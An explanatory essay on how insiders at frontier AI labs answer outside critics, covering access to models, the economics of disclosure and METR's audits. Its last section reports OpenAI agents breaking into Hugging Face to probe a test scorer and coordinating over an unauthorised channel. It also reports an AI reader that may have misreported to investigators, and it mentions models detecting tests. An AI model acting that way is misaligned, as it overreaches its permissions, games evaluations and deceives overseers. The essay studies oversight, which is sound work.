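# Insider objections to outside critics of frontier AI labs

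## Who are the insiders and the outside critics, and what do they disagree about?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which merged with SpaceX in 2026. These companies employ people to make the models safe, and many of those people think the technology could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Critics outside the labs want the companies to slow down, disclose more, accept laws or stop. The labs' employees and defenders tend to reply that the critics can't see what happens inside, ask for things no company could do, forget who would replace those who leave, and hurt the cause by being harsh.

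An insider is a current employee of a frontier lab. An outside critic is anyone who publicly faults a lab's conduct or existence without working for that lab. The same person can be both: an OpenAI researcher who publicly criticizes xAI is an insider at OpenAI and an outside critic of xAI. Someone who leaves a lab becomes a former insider.

### What safety staff do, and why they work there

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) illustrates the work insiders do. Some of the company's researchers make models more capable at all kinds of tasks. Others work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to behave as its makers intend. They develop training methods that make a model more helpful, honest and harmless. Their colleagues check whether those methods worked. They examine the model's internals, try to make it misbehave, and try to find out whether its good behaviour will carry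 over to a more capable model.

The boundary between safety research and ordinary product work is blurry. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The technique improves a model's behaviour and makes money. Anthropic acknowledged a running argument over whether it was "really" safety research, and answered that it was, because later safety methods grew out of it. A critic can accept that history and still think that safety staff help to sell technology they consider dangerous.

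Some people who fear an AI catastrophe work at companies that might cause one, partly because they think some safety research requires large models. Anthropic argued in 2023 that the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety techniques work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how those techniques change as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will also have to come from large models. The company acknowledged that research done for safety's sake might speed up the arrival of dangerous systems.

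Insiders also point to competitors. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet". It reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave an unusually full personal version of this argument when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he says a frontier company is well placed to set norms for the industry, publish alignment research on the newest models, demonstrate frightening behaviour, argue for regulation or a pause, and raise the alarm at the right moment. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, but he is less sure of this than he would like to be.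 He also distrusts any version of the argument that relies on the company doing the right thing when that would severely damage its business.

### Five things critics ask for

Outside critics of frontier AI labs make at least five different demands, and some would burden the companies far more than others.

The outside critics' most drastic demand is that labs stop building new models. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The plaintiffs' announcement, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), singles out the risks of bioweapons and cyberattacks.

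Other critics ask the labs' staff to resign, as the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio did on 8 October 2026 in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

A more modest demand is that companies keep the commitments they have already made. Critics said xAI failed to do so in July 2025, when it released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that labs usually publish alongside a new model. The company had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025).

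Another issue is disclosure. In September 2026, more than 100 experts signed a letter asking every frontier company to let independent evaluators work inside it (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*). The evaluators would review models, harmful incidents, training, deployment and safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI had already pledged to admit some evaluators.

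Insiders and outside critics also disagree about regulation. On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, and to keep a registry of serious incidents. They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

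A person can hold one of these positions without the others. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he asks for incident reports, minimum standards and independent checks, but not for a halt. He thinks even holding progress at its present pace could be a win.

### The four objections, and what each one is a reply to

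Stripped to premises and conclusion, the insiders' objections run as follows.

1. Access: judging whether a lab behaves safely takes knowledge of its models, data and decisions, outsiders have little of that knowledge, and so their verdicts deserve less weight than the insiders' own.
2. Impossible demands: a company that stopped alone would hand its lead to less careful rivals while the race went on, and so critics should not ask a single company to stop.
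3. Replaceability: if a careful researcher quits, someone else will take the job and will probably care less about safety, and so quitting makes matters worse.
4. Credibility: people who warn about AI have a limited stock of public trust, harsh or exaggerated attacks use it up, and so harsh critics set back a cause they share with the insiders.

The access objection is strongest against charges about conduct, such as the charge that a lab broke a promise or cut corners in testing. Its premise, that outsiders know too little to judge, has decent support. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that even the outside evaluators companies rely on often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. In August, Fortune (2026) published a piece arguing for legally required outside verification, which acknowledged that most expertise on frontier safety is inside the companies.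 But a critic who wants disclosure can use the same premise to argue that labs should tell outsiders more.

The objection that critics demand the impossible applies most naturally to the demand to stop building, especially when a critic addresses one company. A lab that slowed down unilaterally would risk falling behind less cautious rivals, as Fortune (2026) summarised the experts' view in July. The objection is weaker against the San Francisco lawsuit, which names five companies at once, although developers in China would carry on. It does not apply to the demand for regulation, since common rules are exactly what a company would need if it could not slow down by itself. It is also a poor excuse for breaking a voluntary promise, such as the one xAI signed in Seoul.

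The replaceability argument is a reply to critics who tell insiders to resign. Benton describes his former colleagues as caught between stopping, which would let less conscientious people take their place, and continuing, which may mean taking part in enormous harm. The calculated bet is the same argument applied to a whole lab, so it also bears on the demand to "stop building".

The credibility objection differs from the others because it concerns how critics speak rather than whether they are right, so an insider could raise it against any of the five demands without refuting it. Carlsmith applies a version of it to Anthropic, saying that if the company's technical warnings carry unusual weight, it should use its "crying danger" points wisely.

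None of the four is a direct reply to the demand for regulation, and many people at the labs say they agree with that demand. The disagreement is about what the companies do. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained in September 2026 that technology firms have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A few weeks later, Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that OpenAI had come to support a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California. OpenAI researchers said they had helped push the company to do so.

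### How far the two camps overlap

Several senior employees of frontier AI labs have publicly expressed alarm about AI, so concern about its dangers doesn't neatly separate insiders from outside critics. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, he said so in September 2026 in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in protest. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, added in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. Axios reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote the same month that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

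For comparison, the typical machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. These insiders are no less worried than their field, though the comparison is loose because the survey is four years old and Hubinger's figure covers a single decade.

The lab employees who post about extinction are not a random sample, because people who worry about it are more likely to post. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks and raced anyway. Some prominent researchers reject the premise. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, did not sign the October scientists' letter and regards the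 recent security incidents mainly as engineering failures, Reuters reported. People do disagree about the danger, but the division is not between insiders and critics.

Carlsmith's views show how close the two sides can come. He puts the probability that the technology destroys humanity's future in the double digits, and believes that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He writes that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to try with what is known now. In his view, the only viable justification for trying is that somebody else may do it anyway. The plaintiffs in San Francisco could accept nearly all of that, but they disagree when he denies that Anthropic should therefore shut down on its own.

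At that step, they disagree largely about what rivals, governments and replacement hires would do if a lab or a researcher stepped back. The usual term is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if someone acts and what would have happened otherwise. Two people can agree exactly on how great the danger is and still disagree about this.

Some people have moved between the two groups. Benton left Anthropic for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and the companies' own assessments of their risk. David Duvenaud, who once led an evaluations team at Anthropic, signed the September letter on independent evaluators and said that companies should not be "grading their own homework". Fortune (2026) reported in January that OpenAI's former policy chief had founded a nonprofit institute to press for independent safety audits. Carlsmith moved the other way, from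 outside the labs to a job inside one.

Insiders criticise rival labs, too. In July 2025, after xAI's chatbot had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", the OpenAI safety researcher Boaz Barak called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He complained that the company had published no system card and no information about tests for dangerous capabilities. Futurism reported that he had hesitated to post because he worked for a competitor, but wrote that "it's not about competition". Marks called the missing safety report "reckless" and publicly wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no results.

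Barak and Marks condemned xAI for publishing nothing, though they knew no more about its internal testing than any journalist did. Their criticism seems fair, and if it was, lack of access cannot disqualify all outside criticism. Outsiders can check whether a promised document exists much more easily than they can judge the quality of the testing behind it.

### A short chronology

- 2021: Researchers who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic with the stated aim of putting safety first.
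- March 2023: Anthropic announced plans for public commitments to build models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. These became its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- July 2023: At a White House meeting, several leading labs promised to publish reports on major new models.
- May 2024: xAI and other labs signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- July 2025: xAI released Grok 4, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it in public.
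- February 2026: The safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, writing that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Two co-founders of xAI quit within 24 hours of each other the same week, according to CNN (2026).
- July 2026: OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI developers published a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported.
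- September 2026: Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Public attention to AI risk surged, and the heads of several labs called for a slowdown, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House that had no formal means of enforcement.
- October 2026: OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bengio published his appeal to lab staff, and the 400 scientists published theirs to governments.
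- November 2026: Public Citizen and its allies filed their lawsuit.

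## Can outsiders judge a company whose models and decisions they cannot see?

Anyone could confirm online that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4. Most complaints about frontier labs are harder to check. A critic who says that a model hides its abilities, or that executives dropped a safeguard to beat a rival, is talking about things only the company's staff can see.

Insiders raise two objections about access. The technical objection is that outsiders don't have the newest models or the means to look inside them. The other is that outsiders see what a company did but never hear the reasons its leaders gave to staff. These objections count against different criticisms.

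### The technical version

An outside researcher usually works with a publicly available model, while the company has moved on to a stronger one. The researcher also lacks access to the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training that determine its behavior), the training data, and the logs of how the company's own staff use the model. If Anthropic is right that some safety research requires the largest models, some criticism presumably requires them too. Outsiders also had no way to check Dan Hendrycks's assurance that xAI had tested Grok 4.

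Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in protest, said that models knowing they are being tested used to be science fiction and is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). An outsider who tests a model and sees good behaviour may therefore be seeing behaviour that the model shows only in tests. Employees have the same problem, but they can at least compare the test with records of the model at work.

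In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google told the European Union that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) quotes the remark and calls it unsubstantiated. Google and Anthropic are different companies, so neither has contradicted itself. Still, if Google was right, an outsider who can query a model is not badly placed to judge it.

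The technical version of the objection does weaken confident claims about a model's insides, such as that it has hidden goals, that its safety training was superficial, or that an unreleased successor is already out of control. It weakens confident claims that a model is safe just as much, because it gives outsiders who can't tell whether a model is dangerous no reason to assume that it isn't.

### What different kinds of access allow

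How well outsiders can judge a company depends on what it lets them see. Casper and colleagues sorted this access into categories that later researchers have kept using.

| Kind of access | What the outsider gets | What the outsider can then examine |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to chosen inputs | Behaviour on the inputs that someone thought to try |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Abilities, measured more precisely, and weaknesses that cleverer attacks expose |
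| White-box | Weights, internal activity and the freedom to retrain the model | Dormant abilities, and the mechanisms behind a behaviour |
| Outside-the-box | Code, data, documents and the company's own test results | Whether the company trained and tested the model sensibly |

Black-box testers can't try every input, so a model may behave well on thousands of questions and badly on one that no tester imagined. They also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model's training or from a separate filter that blocks certain answers. And a developer who knows what the test contains can adjust the model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault.

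White-box access helps with much of this. A tester who can retrain a model, for instance, can find out whether it still has a harmful ability that its safety training taught it not to show. But even with complete access to the weights, an outsider needs documents to find out whether the company's own tests were honest or its data were poor.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing, the most limited kind of access, as the minimum that any auditor should have, because its results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. A theory about a model's internal activity can be wrong, but a dangerous answer is direct evidence of the model's behaviour. The argument works better for bad results than for good ones. If an outsider gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, inside knowledge can't refute that result. A refusal is weaker evidence, because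 the model may have detected the test or the company may be running a different version elsewhere.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) worry that an auditor can be right that a lab's flagship model is well controlled and still miss a riskier system. A lab has many models at any time, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Changing a filter or adding a tool can also make a month-old audit result out of date. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

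Evaluators usually get much less access. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few had early or privileged access. They also get little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, two of the better-connected evaluators, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, from black-box queries with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information, and suggest the higher levels for models with a large jump in ability.

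They also point out that better access can clear a company of a false charge. A rushed evaluator may mistake a fluke for a dangerous ability, but with more time and context can rerun the test and withdraw the charge. So a lab whose staff believe that critics exaggerate has its own reason to give those critics more access.

### The decision version

The best-documented argument over whether outsiders can judge decisions they cannot see began in November 2025, when the AI safety campaigner Mikhail Samin published a long essay on an internet forum popular with AI safety researchers. He argued that people should not trust Anthropic unless its governance changed. He alleged that its leaders had given early investors and others the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, but that it later did. He said that it had lobbied to weaken safety bills in California and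 New York while presenting itself as supporting regulation, and that it had quietly dropped commitments from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). He thought employees might have an explanation for each item, but that they should look at all of them together and ask what sort of company would do these things.

A member of Anthropic's alignment team, replying beneath the essay, agreed with some of the underlying facts but strongly disagreed with the framing, and said that several of the sources had lied about Anthropic before. The employee also claimed to have "a lot of non-public information" that pointed in very different directions, and had written down in advance what would make them quit. An OpenAI employee defended both companies, writing that many critiques of them were based on "unrealistic and naive world views" and that leaders had changed their minds because the field kept changing.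 A former OpenAI researcher accepted that there was evidence of shady conduct, but thought people outside the labs underestimated "how many balls lab leaders have up in the air" and how easily a broadly trustworthy person might drop a few.

The strongest form of the objection about decisions is that organisations act for reasons outsiders can't see. A company might oppose a bill out of greed, or because it thinks the bill can't pass and a weaker one can, and its letter to the legislature could look much the same either way.

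Parts of the discussion support the insiders. Samin had quoted an Anthropic employee as saying in early 2023 that the company wanted to stay near the front of the field but not at the very front. The quotation turned out to be someone else's recollection of a conversation, and he removed it and apologized. He had also suggested that Anthropic was as focused on making money as OpenAI. The former OpenAI researcher asked how he could know, since the answer would depend on how each company divided its staff, computing power and executives' time. Another reader raised a similar objection to a claim that an Anthropic co-founder had pressed a congressman to override state AI laws, saying that an outsider who didn't know what the congressman already intended couldn't tell whether the co-founder had pushed the idea or merely discussed it.

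Other parts of the dispute required no inside knowledge. Anyone can compare two versions of Anthropic's RSP and see what was removed. When the company adopted a third version in 2026, an employee insisted that updating a policy and violating it were "completely different actions". A critic answered that most people had taken the policy to mean that the company would not release dangerous systems, and had not understood it to mean "unless we publicly change our mind first". Both were reading the same public documents, but they disagreed about what counts as a promise, and an employee has no special authority on that question.

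Lobbying falls somewhere in between. One critic said Anthropic had worked hard to water down SB 1047, the Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, that it had tried to kill the bill, and that only internal pressure had made it behave better than its rivals. A defender of the company called the three claims "complicated, false, and false". The defender said the first was complicated because Anthropic had wanted to replace a strong bill that could not succeed with a weaker one that could. Readers could dispute this reason without anyone disclosing a secret, and one asked whether a major lab's support would itself have improved the original bill's chances.

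So the objection that outsiders can't see a company's decisions is a fair answer to claims about motive and what leaders knew. It has little force against charges that a company broke a public promise, lobbied for a change that appears in its own letters, or published a risk estimate that doesn't follow from the evidence presented with it. Critics would do well to lead with these charges. The former OpenAI researcher similarly asked Samin to make fewer accusations and, in each, to name a standard that Anthropic ought to meet and show that it had failed.

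### Why an explanation given only to staff does not help outsiders

When the Anthropic employee appealed to private information, a reader replied that such comments often contained nothing an outsider could evaluate, and so amounted to a request to "defer to your judgement".

Another participant developed this into the best argument in the thread. Suppose the leaders have explained every awkward incident internally, and staff find the explanations convincing. One would expect this whether the leaders were still pursuing the company's mission and telling the truth, or had drifted from the mission and were using their persuasiveness, and facts that only they have, to keep employees content. An outsider who learns only that staff are satisfied can't tell which is happening. Samin said this wasn't an accurate summary of his own views, but the argument is still a strong one.

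A third participant found the choice too stark, and said that a plot to deceive the staff would be hard to keep up at a company full of the kind of people who had left OpenAI in protest. The participant thought it more plausible that well-meaning leaders make biased judgements, report events in ways that flatter themselves, or neglect things. That seems right to me of large organisations generally, but it doesn't make the private explanation reliable, because a leader who has fooled himself can be just as convincing as one who is correct.

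People with full access don't agree with one another either. Fortune (2026) reported that by September 2026 more than 1,300 lab employees had signed the July letter on slowing automated AI development. Coxon's testimony partly favours his old employer, Anthropic. He told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he left because he expected that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." That is a prediction about incentives, which an outsider can assess about as well as he can. Working at a lab can shape people's views as well as inform them. Coxon described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" inside the company about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing on.

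### When silence is evidence

Critics also reply that the company decides what outsiders can see, and that it could publish a good explanation if it has one.

Two economics papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, worked out the logic of this reply for sellers who know more than buyers about their products. If sellers can prove quality at no cost, the seller with the best product will do so, because otherwise buyers will assume it is average. Buyers then know that any silent seller does not have the best product, so the seller with the second-best product gains by disclosing too, and then the third. This continues until only the worst sellers are silent, and buyers take silence as a sign of poor quality.

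The result holds only if buyers know that the seller has the information, the seller cannot lie about it, and disclosure costs nothing. These are strong assumptions, and frontier labs don't fit them neatly. An invented example shows how much the last assumption matters.

Suppose 200 labs have each done something that looks bad, and half of them handle safety adequately. Before learning more about a particular lab, an outsider should put the chance that it is adequate at 50%. Of the 100 adequate labs, 80 have a good explanation for what they did, as do 30 of the 100 inadequate ones, since even a careless company sometimes has a good reason.

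Now suppose disclosure is easy, and 90% of the labs with a good explanation publish it. Then 72 adequate labs and 27 inadequate ones publish. That leaves 28 adequate and 73 inadequate labs silent, so the chance that a silent lab is adequate is 28 in 101, or about 28%, down from 50% before taking its silence into account.

If disclosure is hard and only 10% of the labs with a good explanation publish it, then 8 adequate and 3 inadequate labs publish, while 92 adequate and 97 inadequate labs stay silent. The chance that a silent lab is adequate is 92 in 189, or about 49%. Since the chance was 50% before any lab published, the outsider learns almost nothing from a lab's silence.

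| Share of good explanations that labs publish | Chance that a silent lab is adequate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 22% |
| 90% | 28% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 10% | 49% |

The same numbers show how insiders and outsiders can reasonably disagree. An employee who hears a good explanation should put the chance that the lab is adequate at 80 in 110, or about 73%, whether or not the company ever publishes the explanation. An outsider who hears nothing should stay at 49% or drop as low as 28%. But 73% is far from certain, and it would fall to 57% if the leaders of inadequate labs were persuasive enough that 60 of them, rather than 30, could offer an explanation that sounded good.

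The arithmetic can also be applied to Samin's advice to look at all the incidents together. If five unexplained incidents were independent, they would lower the estimate to below 1% where disclosure is easy, but only to about 43% where it is hard. They are unlikely to be independent, though, because a single cautious legal department could be the reason all five went unexplained.

### What disclosure really costs

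Everything therefore turns on how costly it would be for a lab to explain itself, and the answer varies with the subject.

The most serious risk of disclosure is to security, because a full account of why a safeguard is adequate may also show people how to get around it. Labs already withhold details of how someone might use a model to make biological or chemical weapons, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many such details should stay confidential.

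Trade secrets can leak in less obvious ways. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out the model's size and some of its design. An evaluator who works for several labs might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising visitors also takes staff away from other work.

A company facing a lawsuit, as five AI developers now are, has reason to fear that a frank explanation will be used in court. A company may also keep quiet because of customer contracts, employees' privacy, or confidentiality terms it chose for itself.

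These reasons against disclosure apply only weakly to the questions that Samin's critics and defenders spent most of their time on. Anthropic could state what its leaders told investors about the frontier, or why it removed a particular sentence from the RSP, without giving away a weapon recipe or model design, though it might face some legal risk and embarrassment. Silence on such questions should count against a company, but by less than the 90% case suggests. Silence about why the staff believe that a filter against bioweapons works should hardly count at all.

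A company can still show independent reviewers material that is too dangerous to publish. Charnock and colleagues list methods that other industries use routinely, including non-disclosure agreements, reading rooms on the company's premises and temporary accounts. A company can also let evaluators run tests on a model's internals through a controlled connection without handing over the weights. METR worked partly from confidential material when it assessed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

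This kind of access can cover decisions as well as models. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors would spend months reading records of decisions and interviewing staff in several departments to compare what the company does with what its policies require. They would hear the explanations employees hear and could check them against those records.

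Independent evaluators could still be deceived. By the same account, audits at the two lower levels may catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception, and the two higher levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. Companies also have considerable influence over when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. But confidential review avoids much of the harm of disclosure. An outsider who hears that a good explanation exists but is too sensitive to publish can reasonably ask whether any independent evaluator has examined it, and can hold it against the company if none has.

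## What have outsiders found when companies gave them access?

If critics think badly of frontier labs only because they can't see inside them, outsiders who get access should come away with a better opinion. METR has tested this more often than anyone else. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and in 2026 it examined internal records at Anthropic and OpenAI closely enough to compare them with some of the companies' public statements. xAI is not on METR's list of partners. The evidence therefore comes from companies that agreed to be examined, which probably have less to hide than companies that did not.

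### Is AI speeding up AI research at Anthropic?

Anthropic uses its models to help build their successors. If this makes progress much faster, the company has less time to find out whether each new model is safe. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) therefore sets a threshold for such acceleration, and the company assesses how close it is to that threshold in its risk reports.

In its May review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticized the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research might speed up a great deal before AI could do all of it. A careful reader of the public report could have raised some of these complaints, but METR's next assessment depended on access.

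METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They did the work of about two and a half full-time employees and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR called the access "unprecedented" in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic provided measurements from several stages of training, figures on computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, but it could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

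Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team.

Part of the evidence is an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

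So the benchmark results that METR could publish are compatible with almost no acceleration and with nearly a tripling. METR settled on a doubling partly because of other evidence, most of which the public can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and that it redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and to say whether its findings depended on it. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

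Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", Brinsa reports.

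Anthropic's reason is respectable. Someone worried about an AI race should strongly oppose publishing a recipe for faster training, so silence on that subject is weak evidence against the company. It is harder to see why Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. It dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter. The former OpenAI researcher who questioned Mikhail Samin's claims about Anthropic's priorities had said that the answer depended partly on this division. METR could have examined the figures without publishing them, so fear of helping competitors doesn't seem a sufficient explanation.

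Access also revealed how uncertain the insiders were. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The polls did not measure how fast the company's models improve, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Staff had no consensus on what was speeding up model improvement. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause, while METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October.

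### The public and private versions of the August risk report

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had said in August about how much AI was accelerating its research. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version that METR read was less definite, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". When METR worked through the private figures, one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

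METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's main judgement that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that by her reading of the November assessment and the RSP, the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by Mowshowitz).

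Anthropic was right about the danger, as far as METR could tell, and its critics had a fair complaint about its candour. The gap between 1.97 and 2 hardly matters, but the difference between "not yet" and "plausibly already" matters a lot to someone who wants to know whether a company has passed a warning line. No outsider could have found the discrepancy by studying the public report.

The case also supports the insiders' claim that people without access get things wrong. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, Mowshowitz writes, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Someone who looked only at public models could attribute the recent progress to a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived. Scores from unreleased models made that explanation hard to defend. But these outsiders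 had overestimated how much time was left, whereas insiders usually accuse critics of exaggerating the danger.

Mowshowitz was not surprised, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying much the same in public. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. An outsider who believed the labs' warnings would have been more accurate than several experts who did not believe them.

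### What OpenAI let investigators see after the Hugging Face break-in

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two METR staff members and Greenblatt to investigate the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigators' access in unusual detail.

OpenAI and the investigators had planned two days on the company's premises, but the investigators spent six there over three visits, because they kept pointing out gaps in the data and OpenAI kept filling them. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Later they received 1,196, including some duplicates of the first set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used a particular message board. The transcripts included the agents' unedited written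 reasoning. The investigators also spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They substantially revised their report after each return visit, and it would have been considerably worse if they had left after two days.

The outsiders could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also locked away from its own researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI's terms allowed much less than METR thought a thorough investigation would need. METR's requirements, which The Decoder reported in July, included running every model involved and searching the training data for similar behaviour.

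OpenAI also chose which dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request. The questions were about the agents, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned, and whether they hid what they were doing. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how good the company's own investigation and repairs were, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. A critic of OpenAI would mostly want to know about the excluded subjects, because they concern the company's conduct.

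Within those limits, the investigators still reported unfavourable findings about OpenAI's models. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a channel nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents joined even though they recognised that it lay outside their assigned tasks. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, which corrects the common account that they were trying to steal its answers. The investigators had to read the agents' reasoning to establish this.

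But even the investigators couldn't read most of the evidence themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so they had AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. The same model also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators caught it making mistakes and describing the attackers' conduct too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. OpenAI's own staff have the same difficulty with records on this scale, which makes working inside the company less of an advantage.

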